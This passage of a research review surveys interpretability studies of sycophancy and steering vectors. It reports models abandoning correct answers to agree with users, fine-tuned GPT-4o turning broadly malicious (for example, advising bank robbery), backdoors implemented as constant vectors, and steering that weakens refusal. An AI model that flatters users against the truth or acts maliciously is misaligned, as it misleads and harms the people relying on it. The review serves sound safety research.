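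They would also make steering selective. Adding *A* − *T* pushes the model toward agreeing and toward saying something false. Both pushes favor the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they work against each other when the user is right. This explanation is an inference from the study's design, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

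### Testing both sides of a topic

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tested whether a steering vector also suppresses agreement with true statements, and got a less encouraging result. Buchan gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposing claims on 25 topics, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", or "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round". Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, share its genuine opinion, and answer yes or no before explaining.

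Testing both sides of a question helps distinguish sycophancy from preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed with the opposite claim, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. On seven topics, including pets, seasons, and tea or coffee, it agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, and Buchan counted these as sycophantic.

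The steering vector was the average layer-8 activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. Adding twice this vector had very different effects on two groups of statements with similar starting points.

| Statements | Agreement before steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides of the sycophantic topics | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| True statements of scientific or historical fact | 95.7% | 14.3% |

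Another summary in the same paper gives the reduction for true statements as 20%. Either way, the vector made the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. An evaluation that used only false statements would not have shown this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

Buchan argues that the similar baselines rule out a uniform push toward disagreement, which should have reduced both kinds of agreement equally. But agreement rates near 100% can hide large differences in how strongly a model favors "yes". These differences are clearer in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Log odds of 3 correspond to 95% agreement and log odds of 8 to 99.97%, which would be hard to tell apart with 20 trials per statement. Subtracting 5 from both gives −2 and 3, or 12% and 95% agreement. A uniform push could therefore remove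 most agreement about cats and barely affect agreement about the shape of the Earth. Buchan comes close to this explanation by suggesting that a model's willingness to agree with both sides may reflect how shallow its agreement is.

The model's activations did distinguish the two kinds of agreement. Buchan found the main dimensions of variation in each group and measured how closely the two sets aligned, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alignment was 0.15, compared with 0.32 when the same activations were divided at random. The steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets, so it could not target either one alone. Buchan concludes that researchers may be able to read a distinction from the activations without being able to use it for steering.

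It is less certain what the activations distinguish. One group consisted mostly of claims about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other of claims about science and history. The random divisions mixed these subjects, so the difference in subject matter could explain much of the result.

The sycophancy depended on the prompt. When Buchan removed the casual prompt's instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering. The model may have been following an instruction to be friendly more than deferring to anyone's judgment. Steering at half strength reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% under the neutral prompt, but by only 3% under the casual one.

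### Why the two results differ

Unlike Buchan, Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement almost unchanged. One difference is that Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, a quarter of the way through the model. In Qwen3-30B, which has 48 layers, the same relative depth is layer 12, where the two agreement directions had only begun to separate. Selective steering in that model started around layer 20.

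But the layer probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Buchan reports that steering at layer 16 also reduced both kinds of agreement. Layer 16 is halfway through the model, and the directions in Qwen were nearly unrelated at that depth. Buchan's steering had almost no effect at layer 24.

The choice of contrast seems more important. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, and acknowledges that this builds general agreement into the vector. In terms of the two features above, this contrast gives roughly −*A*, which works against agreement whether or not the user is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared one kind of agreement with everything else, which gives *A* − *T*. Both results could then hold in the same model at the same layer. This too is an inference, since neither study tried both contrasts on the same questions.

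The studies also used "sycophantic" differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues used it to mean accepting a false claim, while most of Buchan's sycophantic topics had no correct answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether this difference matters. In their conversations, the assistant first corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers computed one steering vector from the factual conversations and another from the opinion ones.

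In Gemma 3 12B the two vectors were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of conversation as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B the similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector could change the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector could change it by only 19. Results about false claims may therefore not carry over to opinions in Llama, the family that Buchan studied. But Baez and colleagues did not compare sycophancy with justified agreement, so their experiment does not settle the disagreement.

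A vector can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't built from data about sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), the vectors came from models playing roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. They were nearly at right angles to a purpose-built sycophancy vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value, but on average they achieved 68% of its effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. In Qwen, random vectors of the same length also reduced sycophancy, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. As with refusal, vectors that point in different directions can act through the same later components, and Kelkar and colleagues do not claim to have found separate mechanisms.

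Their check on factual accuracy seems to be only weak evidence against Buchan. Qwen gave the correct fact for all 16 test claims when steered with the Skeptic, Judge or sycophancy vector, but only eight of those claims were true. Even if steering spoiled 14% of replies to true claims, all eight replies would be correct about 29% of the time. They also graded replies by whether the correct fact appeared anywhere in them, whereas Buchan counted yes and no answers.

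### How a stated opinion changes the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced how an opinion in the prompt changes a model's answer when nobody intervenes, which steering vectors don't show. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four-choice science questions and kept those it answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong answer. At least one wrong opinion could reverse the model's answer on 32.8% of the questions it reliably knew.

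In one question, the correct answer is helium and the wrong answer that the user prefers is hydrogen. The researchers ran three versions:

| Version | Helium | Hydrogen | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | B | None | D |
| With opinion | D | B | The answer is B | B |
| Labels swapped | B | D | None | B |

The last two versions produce the same letter for different reasons. In one, the model goes along with the user's opinion, and in the other, it correctly chooses helium, which now has that letter. Anything that changes the answer only in the version with the opinion must be related to the opinion, while anything that changes it in both is probably part of answering questions in general.

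Chen and colleagues patched activations from the plain run into each of the other two and measured how far the original answer came back. If *L* is the logit of D minus the logit of B, the recovery is

*R* = (*L* after patching − *L* before patching) / (*L* in the plain run − *L* before patching)

Suppose D leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 after the user states an opinion. If patching one layer makes D lead by 1, then *R* = (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has recovered half the difference.

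When the researchers patched the final token's residual stream into the run with swapped labels, *R* stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the run with the opinion, *R* began to rise around layer 12, but the logit lens gave each of the four letters a probability of about 25% until layer 16. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the final token several layers before any answer became more likely than the others.

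For the helium question, this suggests the following sequence:

1. Around layer 12, attention heads bring information about the user's choice to the final token. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads.
2. From layer 17 on, answer retrieval heads bring an answer to the final token. Without the opinion they retrieve the label of helium, and with it they retrieve the label of hydrogen.
3. The model outputs B.

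Patching individual heads supports the division between the two groups. Among heads from layer 17 on, those that mattered when the labels changed were largely the same ones that mattered when the user stated an opinion. The correlation between the two effects was 0.85 among these heads and 0.26 among earlier ones. The model thus seems to use the same late heads for correct and sycophantic answers, with the early heads redirecting them.

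Removing a single opinion head raised accuracy on the prompts with opinions by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6. Replacing the outputs of the top four opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The model has 1,024 heads, so this is a very concentrated effect. In two other models, more heads share the signal:

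| Model | Largest gain from removing one head | Sycophantic answers left after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 points | 13.5% (4 heads) |
| Mistral 7B | 16 points | 18.6% (10 heads) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 points | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) |

Opinion heads do more than copy an answer letter. Chen and colleagues also had the user describe the preferred answer without naming it, for instance as the lightest and most abundant element instead of hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as before. The overlap was also eight of ten in open-ended trivia questions, which have no answer letters, and in conversations where the user proposed a different answer after the model had given the correct one.

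### When the user only expresses doubt

A user can also make a model change its answer without suggesting another one. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stated opinion with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most important early heads in Llama were the same as before. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two situations fell to 0.27.

Some of the heads that mattered only after "Are you sure?" carried the correct answer, even though the model then abandoned it. Replacing their outputs with those from before the challenge helped restore that answer. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that these heads suppress the original answer, so the model chooses another. Mistral also used largely different heads in response to doubt and to stated opinions. Gemma changed its answer so rarely that only 12 usable examples remained, too few to analyze.

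This is good evidence for the several-controls account, at least for sycophancy as a whole. A model can abandon a correct answer because one set of heads promotes a replacement, or because a mostly different set suppresses the original.

Other studies of how models respond when users question their answers disagree about whether a single direction predicts that a model will give in. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained linear probes to recognize when Gemma 3 4B had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. A probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was 99.6% accurate, but its direction was not the best one for steering. The table shows how often the models were right after the user questioned their first answer.

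| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Steering the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Steering MLP outputs | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Steering selected attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |

Steering a few heads in the middle layers worked best, although in Llama it was barely better than the written instruction. The heads that Genadi and colleagues selected attended especially to the user's expression of doubt.

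By contrast, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found almost no sign of such a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models often gave in, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. For each question, the researchers compared activations from challenges where the model gave in with those from challenges where it did not, then averaged the differences over 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama.

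In the full study, the direction's best scores for separating the two outcomes on questions left out of its calculation were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had set 0.70 in advance as the minimum for a usable direction. A pilot with Qwen had scored 0.81, but it was tested on the same data used to compute the direction. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the prompt contained a challenge, so it could find a strong signal where one existed.

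Aamir and Bin Adil did not try steering, since no direction passed. Their result covers two very small models and one way of looking for a direction. It also concerns the moment before the model replies, whereas Genadi and colleagues trained their probes on examples that included the second answer, often with an apology. Recognizing that a model has given in is probably much easier than predicting that it will.

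Chen and colleagues' findings suggest another, untested reason for the failure. If a head suppresses a particular answer, its output must depend on that answer, which differs for every question. Averaging over many questions would mostly cancel such outputs, so a model could have a strong mechanism for giving in to the user without having a single direction for it.

### Whether the opinion signal is a gate

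In the gating version of the toy model, *s* could turn the arithmetic rules off, but it carried no information about the answer. The opinion signal in Llama has to distinguish hydrogen from the other choices, so it is closer to content. It could still be a gate in a broader sense if it determines which answer the later heads retrieve without supplying that answer.

Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of unrelated trivia questions, in each of which the user endorsed a wrong answer. They copied one head's output from the first question's run into the second's and measured whether the first question's wrong answer became more likely. It should if the head carried the answer itself, but not if the head carried only a reference such as "the answer the user named", because the first question's answer does not appear in the second prompt.

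Answer retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely, while opinion heads had only about one-fifth as much effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads carry mainly a reference, which later heads resolve using the prompt. The result also counts against the idea that opinion heads simply push the output toward a particular word, since such a push should work in any prompt. But opinion heads did have some effect, so they may carry part of the answer too.

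Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, placed a persuasive passage for a wrong answer before multiple-choice questions. They found that a few attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the passage's effect, while MLPs contributed much less. In Llama 3, the most important head was in layer 17, the same depth at which Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval begins.

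This head copies whichever option it attends to. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each option, arranged like the corners of a triangular pyramid. When persuasion succeeded, the output jumped from the correct option's corner to the wrong option's instead of moving gradually. This looks more like a gate than an output push, because the head stops passing on the correct option. The model may still represent the correct answer elsewhere, such as at the option's own token.

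Sun and colleagues found that one number in the representation of each option largely controls where the head attends, and that changing this number changes the answer. At first sight this conflicts with Chen and colleagues, who found the opinion signal at the final token. But the weight that an attention head gives to a token depends on a match between two vectors,

score = *q* · *k*

where *q* comes from the final token and *k* from the token that the head might attend to. An opinion signal at the final token could change *q*, and the number that Sun and colleagues found changes *k*. Either would send the head to a different option. Whether both happen in the same prompt is unknown, and persuasive passages may work differently from a bare opinion.

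The evidence for selection is therefore fairly strong, but the opinion signal selects an answer rather than a way of behaving. It resembles OthelloGPT's representation of the board, which later rules use as input. A refusal direction mainly controls how strongly the model refuses, while an opinion signal needs a different value for each answer a user might prefer.

A model could also have a separate control for how much weight it gives a user's opinion, and training seems to adjust something of this kind. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, before it had learned to act as an assistant, and found that seven of the ten main early heads were the same. The assistant's ten strongest opinion heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the answer retrieval heads had hardly changed. Training had apparently strengthened an existing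 response to stated answers without changing how the model looks up answers.

A general sycophancy vector might work by changing the same weight. Researchers could test this by subtracting such a vector while a user endorses hydrogen, then measuring whether the opinion heads send a weaker signal or the retrieval heads respond less to that signal. If the model answered helium but neither had changed, the vector would be working in some other way.

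## Whether steering uses the model's own switches

Most of the evidence for single-direction control comes from adding a vector and watching the behavior change. On the forced-state account, these results don't show how the model normally works, because a large enough vector might change behavior through a mechanism that no ordinary prompt uses. To test this, researchers have to compare how steering and ordinary prompts change the activations.

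### Steering compared with natural activations

Shih and colleagues began with a case where they could identify the model's own variable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the internal representation of that bit at one token, without changing the written text. If the model uses this representation to track the state, it should apply the next move to the altered state.

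The edit had the intended effect in 80% of trials in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When Shih and colleagues changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the edit had given the model a state to compute from rather than just a fixed answer.

Steering could produce answers similar to those from the model's own computation without changing the activations in the same way. In the first version of the task, a function vector led to the intended next state in 64% of new trials, but only 6 to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the bit. Later layers may have converted the rest into the right form, but the vector did not set the model's own variable directly.

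The main comparison used two language tasks, forming the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten examples and a query. The correct version paired each input with its proper output, and the shuffled version attached the same outputs to the wrong inputs. Shih and colleagues started from the shuffled prompt and measured how much each intervention raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one.

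Their reference intervention replaced the final token's activation with its counterpart from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the effect of every other intervention as a share of this reference effect.

| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
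| Replace the activation at that layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the natural change, enlarged to the vector's length | 61% | −10% |
| Add another task's function vector at the same length | 67% | −3% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 18% | −32% |

"Natural size" means the distance between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long in Qwen (210.8) and 26 times as long in Llama (20.2). A random vector of the same length did much worse in both models, so direction mattered. But in Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the intended task's, so the effect was not specific to that task.

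These figures show that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model would have had at that layer. They are weaker evidence that the model never uses the direction. Shih and colleagues added the function vectors at least five layers before the attention heads whose outputs those vectors average. In an ordinary run, those heads have not yet produced any output at that point, so the natural change along the vectors' direction should be small. The shuffled prompts also still contained Spanish outputs, so both runs may have represented "answer in Spanish", in which case the difference between them would omit it.

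Another of their experiments fits this interpretation. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until about layer 22 in Qwen or layer 18 in Llama to subtract it. If the components that use the signal come after the heads that normally write it, an earlier subtraction would remove the signal before they could use it.

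Hendel and colleagues showed with task vectors that a natural activation can carry a task if it comes from a suitable layer. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, choosing both because steering worked well there. They acknowledge that the task may be represented elsewhere or form in later layers.

They did not test refusal or sycophancy, so their figures for size may not apply to either. Arditi and colleagues added the refusal difference in means at full length, so its size was natural by construction. Buchan's sycophancy vector was twice the average difference. Both vectors could still be unnatural in where they were added. Arditi and colleagues added theirs at every token, whereas an ordinary harmful request may produce the signal at only a few.

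### Dormant pathways

Even a change of natural size can mislead, because it can produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* for a form of activation patching that replaces only the part of an activation lying along one direction.

Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

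*y* = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

The first unit follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the third alone determines the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and an experimenter patches in values from a run with input 5, where the hidden values are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose the experimenter instead patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The activation's component along this direction is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. Adding the difference, 4/√2, along the direction raises each of the first two units by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

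This patch also succeeds, but it leaves the working unit at 1 and activates a unit that no input activates. The activation along the direction differs between the two runs because of the first unit, and changing it affects the output because of the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. It reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, even though patching the entire MLP layer slightly increased that preference. When they dropped the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same test, with reductions of 141% before and 128% after. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

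Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this test can also reject a good direction. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that direction from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of only 1.8. By this standard, the unit that produces the whole output would look like an illusion. They also noted that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything.

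The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether a change in preference that seldom changes the answer is worth explaining, and whether "illusion" is a fair name for a fact about how activations are arranged. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the toy network's coordinates can make the "illusory" direction the working one.

For steering, it matters how researchers choose the direction. A difference in means can't include a unit that is always 0, because such a unit doesn't differ between the two sets of prompts. In the toy network, the difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), which changes the output only through the third unit. Directions found by optimization can include a unit that is otherwise always 0. A difference in means can still make later neurons respond in unusual ways if researchers enlarge it enough.

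*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often produce activations outside the natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but the results can be misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. To find out how often that happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave four language models planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then trained directions to change a model's choice between "he" and "she". With the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of the successful changes depended mainly on the planted pathways.

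On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far the altered activation lies from natural ones identified the misleading successes less well than chance. Holding later neurons within their usual ranges and checking whether the effect survived worked better. When Liu and Chen applied this check to unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one search for directions that control whether a verb is singular or plural, but Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the main direction the model seemed to use from that search. The check can also miss pathways in which each neuron looks normal and only the combination is unusual.

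### Steering that fails or reverses

If a direction were the model's own switch for a behavior, adding it should shift that behavior the same way on most prompts. Early steering studies mostly reported averages, which can hide large differences between prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each question separately, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and two chat models. For several behaviors, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions.

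Some of the variation came from the answer labels, which had nothing to do with the behavior. A vector might work better when the intended answer was labeled "B" than "A", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data that produced the vector. The same behaviors tended to be hard to steer in both models. The models may have no single direction for those behaviors, or the questions may have been a poor way to find one.

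A later version of the method produces persona vectors, which are differences in means for character traits. Researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait, then use it to monitor or suppress the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used this approach for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including extraversion, deception, and talking like a pirate or Marie Curie.

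They expected steering to work better when the positive and negative examples were further apart, but the correlation was −0.045, or practically zero. It is unclear what "further apart" means here, because they describe the separation once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the examples showed the trait. If they measured activations, the result means that a clear internal difference between two sets of examples does not guarantee control.

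As steering strength increased, traits typically became more pronounced up to a moderate strength and then faded, while the replies became steadily less coherent. The table compares average scores out of 100 for steering and for telling the model what role to play.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
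| Persona types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. That fits the idea that a control selects among abilities the model already has. But Llama had the knowledge to play Marie Curie, since it could do so when prompted. The steering vector evidently failed to do what her name in a prompt does, so for public figures it did not reproduce the model's own control well.

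*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors built from activations just before a model began a reply with vectors built from activations during replies that already showed the behavior. The first kind had an average success rate of 48%, and the second about 20%. This is mild evidence that steering imitates a state that naturally leads to the behavior. However, the state before a reply also favors the reply's first words, so a vector that only pushes the output toward those words could have the same advantage.

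### Training that works like steering

The best reply to these doubts is that training itself sometimes changes a model by moving its activations along a direction. Developers often fine-tune a model with an adapter, a small trainable addition to its frozen weights. The smallest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes the output of a weight matrix *W* from *Wh* to

*Wh* + (*a* · *h*)*b*

where *a* and *b* are vectors set by training. Whatever the prompt, the adapter can add only a multiple of *b*. If *a* · *h* is about the same on every prompt, the adapter adds the same vector each time, which is exactly what steering does.

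Larger adapters can behave this way too. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which fine-tuned models generalize surprisingly far beyond their training data. In many of these cases, the adapter essentially added one constant vector, and training a vector directly gave the same generalization. This held even for a backdoor, a behavior that is supposed to appear only after a trigger.

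The most striking example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from training on bad advice in subjects such as health and law. When a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

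They also describe two studies that connect this effect to a single direction. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with adapters as small as rank 1 on one weight matrix. Soligo and colleagues (2025) took the average difference between one fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned replies. Adding this vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them behave better. An arbitrary push into unnatural states would probably not match what several separate training runs had done.

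In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned replies before and after the researchers restored five heads' original outputs.

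| Training data | Before | Top five heads restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 replies to each. It also can't show that unrelated models would converge this way, because all three versions started from the same weights.

These results concern fine-tuned models, which might have acquired a new switch during fine-tuning. The study of GPT-4o suggests that the switch was already there. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on text from the model's original training data and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering toward it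 made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

The feature also tracked behavior without steering. The average increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activation rose noticeably when just 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when the share of bad examples was higher.

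Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, and the model also picks up the rest of its behavior. But GPT-4o seems to have more than one such control. The ten most effective features, several of them related to sarcasm, caused different kinds of misbehavior. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

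If fine-tuning mainly adds a vector, it should shift activations in a similar way on training prompts and on unrelated prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning and found that the shifts on training prompts and on test prompts were moderately to highly similar.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a shift is enough. They averaged the change that fine-tuning on insecure code had made to the activations of Qwen3.5-27B, then added three times that average to the original model's activations. The steered model gave harmful replies in all 16 categories of request they tested, and did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model. At higher steering strengths, its output degenerated and the effect declined.

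A push of three times the average change is much closer to natural size than the vectors Shih and colleagues studied. However, the tests used harmful requests, which the original model almost always refused, so the vector may have weakened refusal without giving the model a malicious character. Steering that matches the result of training also doesn't prove that training worked the same way. Sinii and colleagues used vectors alone to recover most of the gain from full training in mathematics, but full training could have reached similar scores through other changes. The evidence from emergent misalignment is stronger because researchers also removed the direction from models trained without steering.

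### Tests for a native switch

To test whether a direction is the model's own switch, an experimenter should first measure how far ordinary prompts move the activations along it, and then steer by no more than that. The measurement has to come from the layers and tokens where the model normally writes the signal. Otherwise the natural change will look small and any effective push will look enormous, as may have happened with the function vectors. Later components should also respond to the steered change as they do to the natural one. For refusal, that would mean checking whether ordinary harmful requests use the same tenth of the connections that Cheng and colleagues found by steering.

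Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding it, but it too can create unnatural activations. Suppose the average value along a direction is 20 for harmless prompts and 30 for harmful ones. Setting the value to 0 probably takes it below the range that ordinary prompts produce. Setting it to 20 instead tests the same idea within that range.

The direction should also predict what the model does when nobody intervenes. It should predict, before the reply begins, which of several similar requests the model will refuse, since a direction for the subject matter alone could separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The sycophancy direction that Aamir and Bin Adil tested failed at this kind of prediction. The toxic persona feature did predict unsteered behavior, but only by distinguishing one fine-tuned model from another. That leaves open whether it also predicts which prompts will draw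 a malicious answer from the same model, as a switch that operates during each reply would have to.
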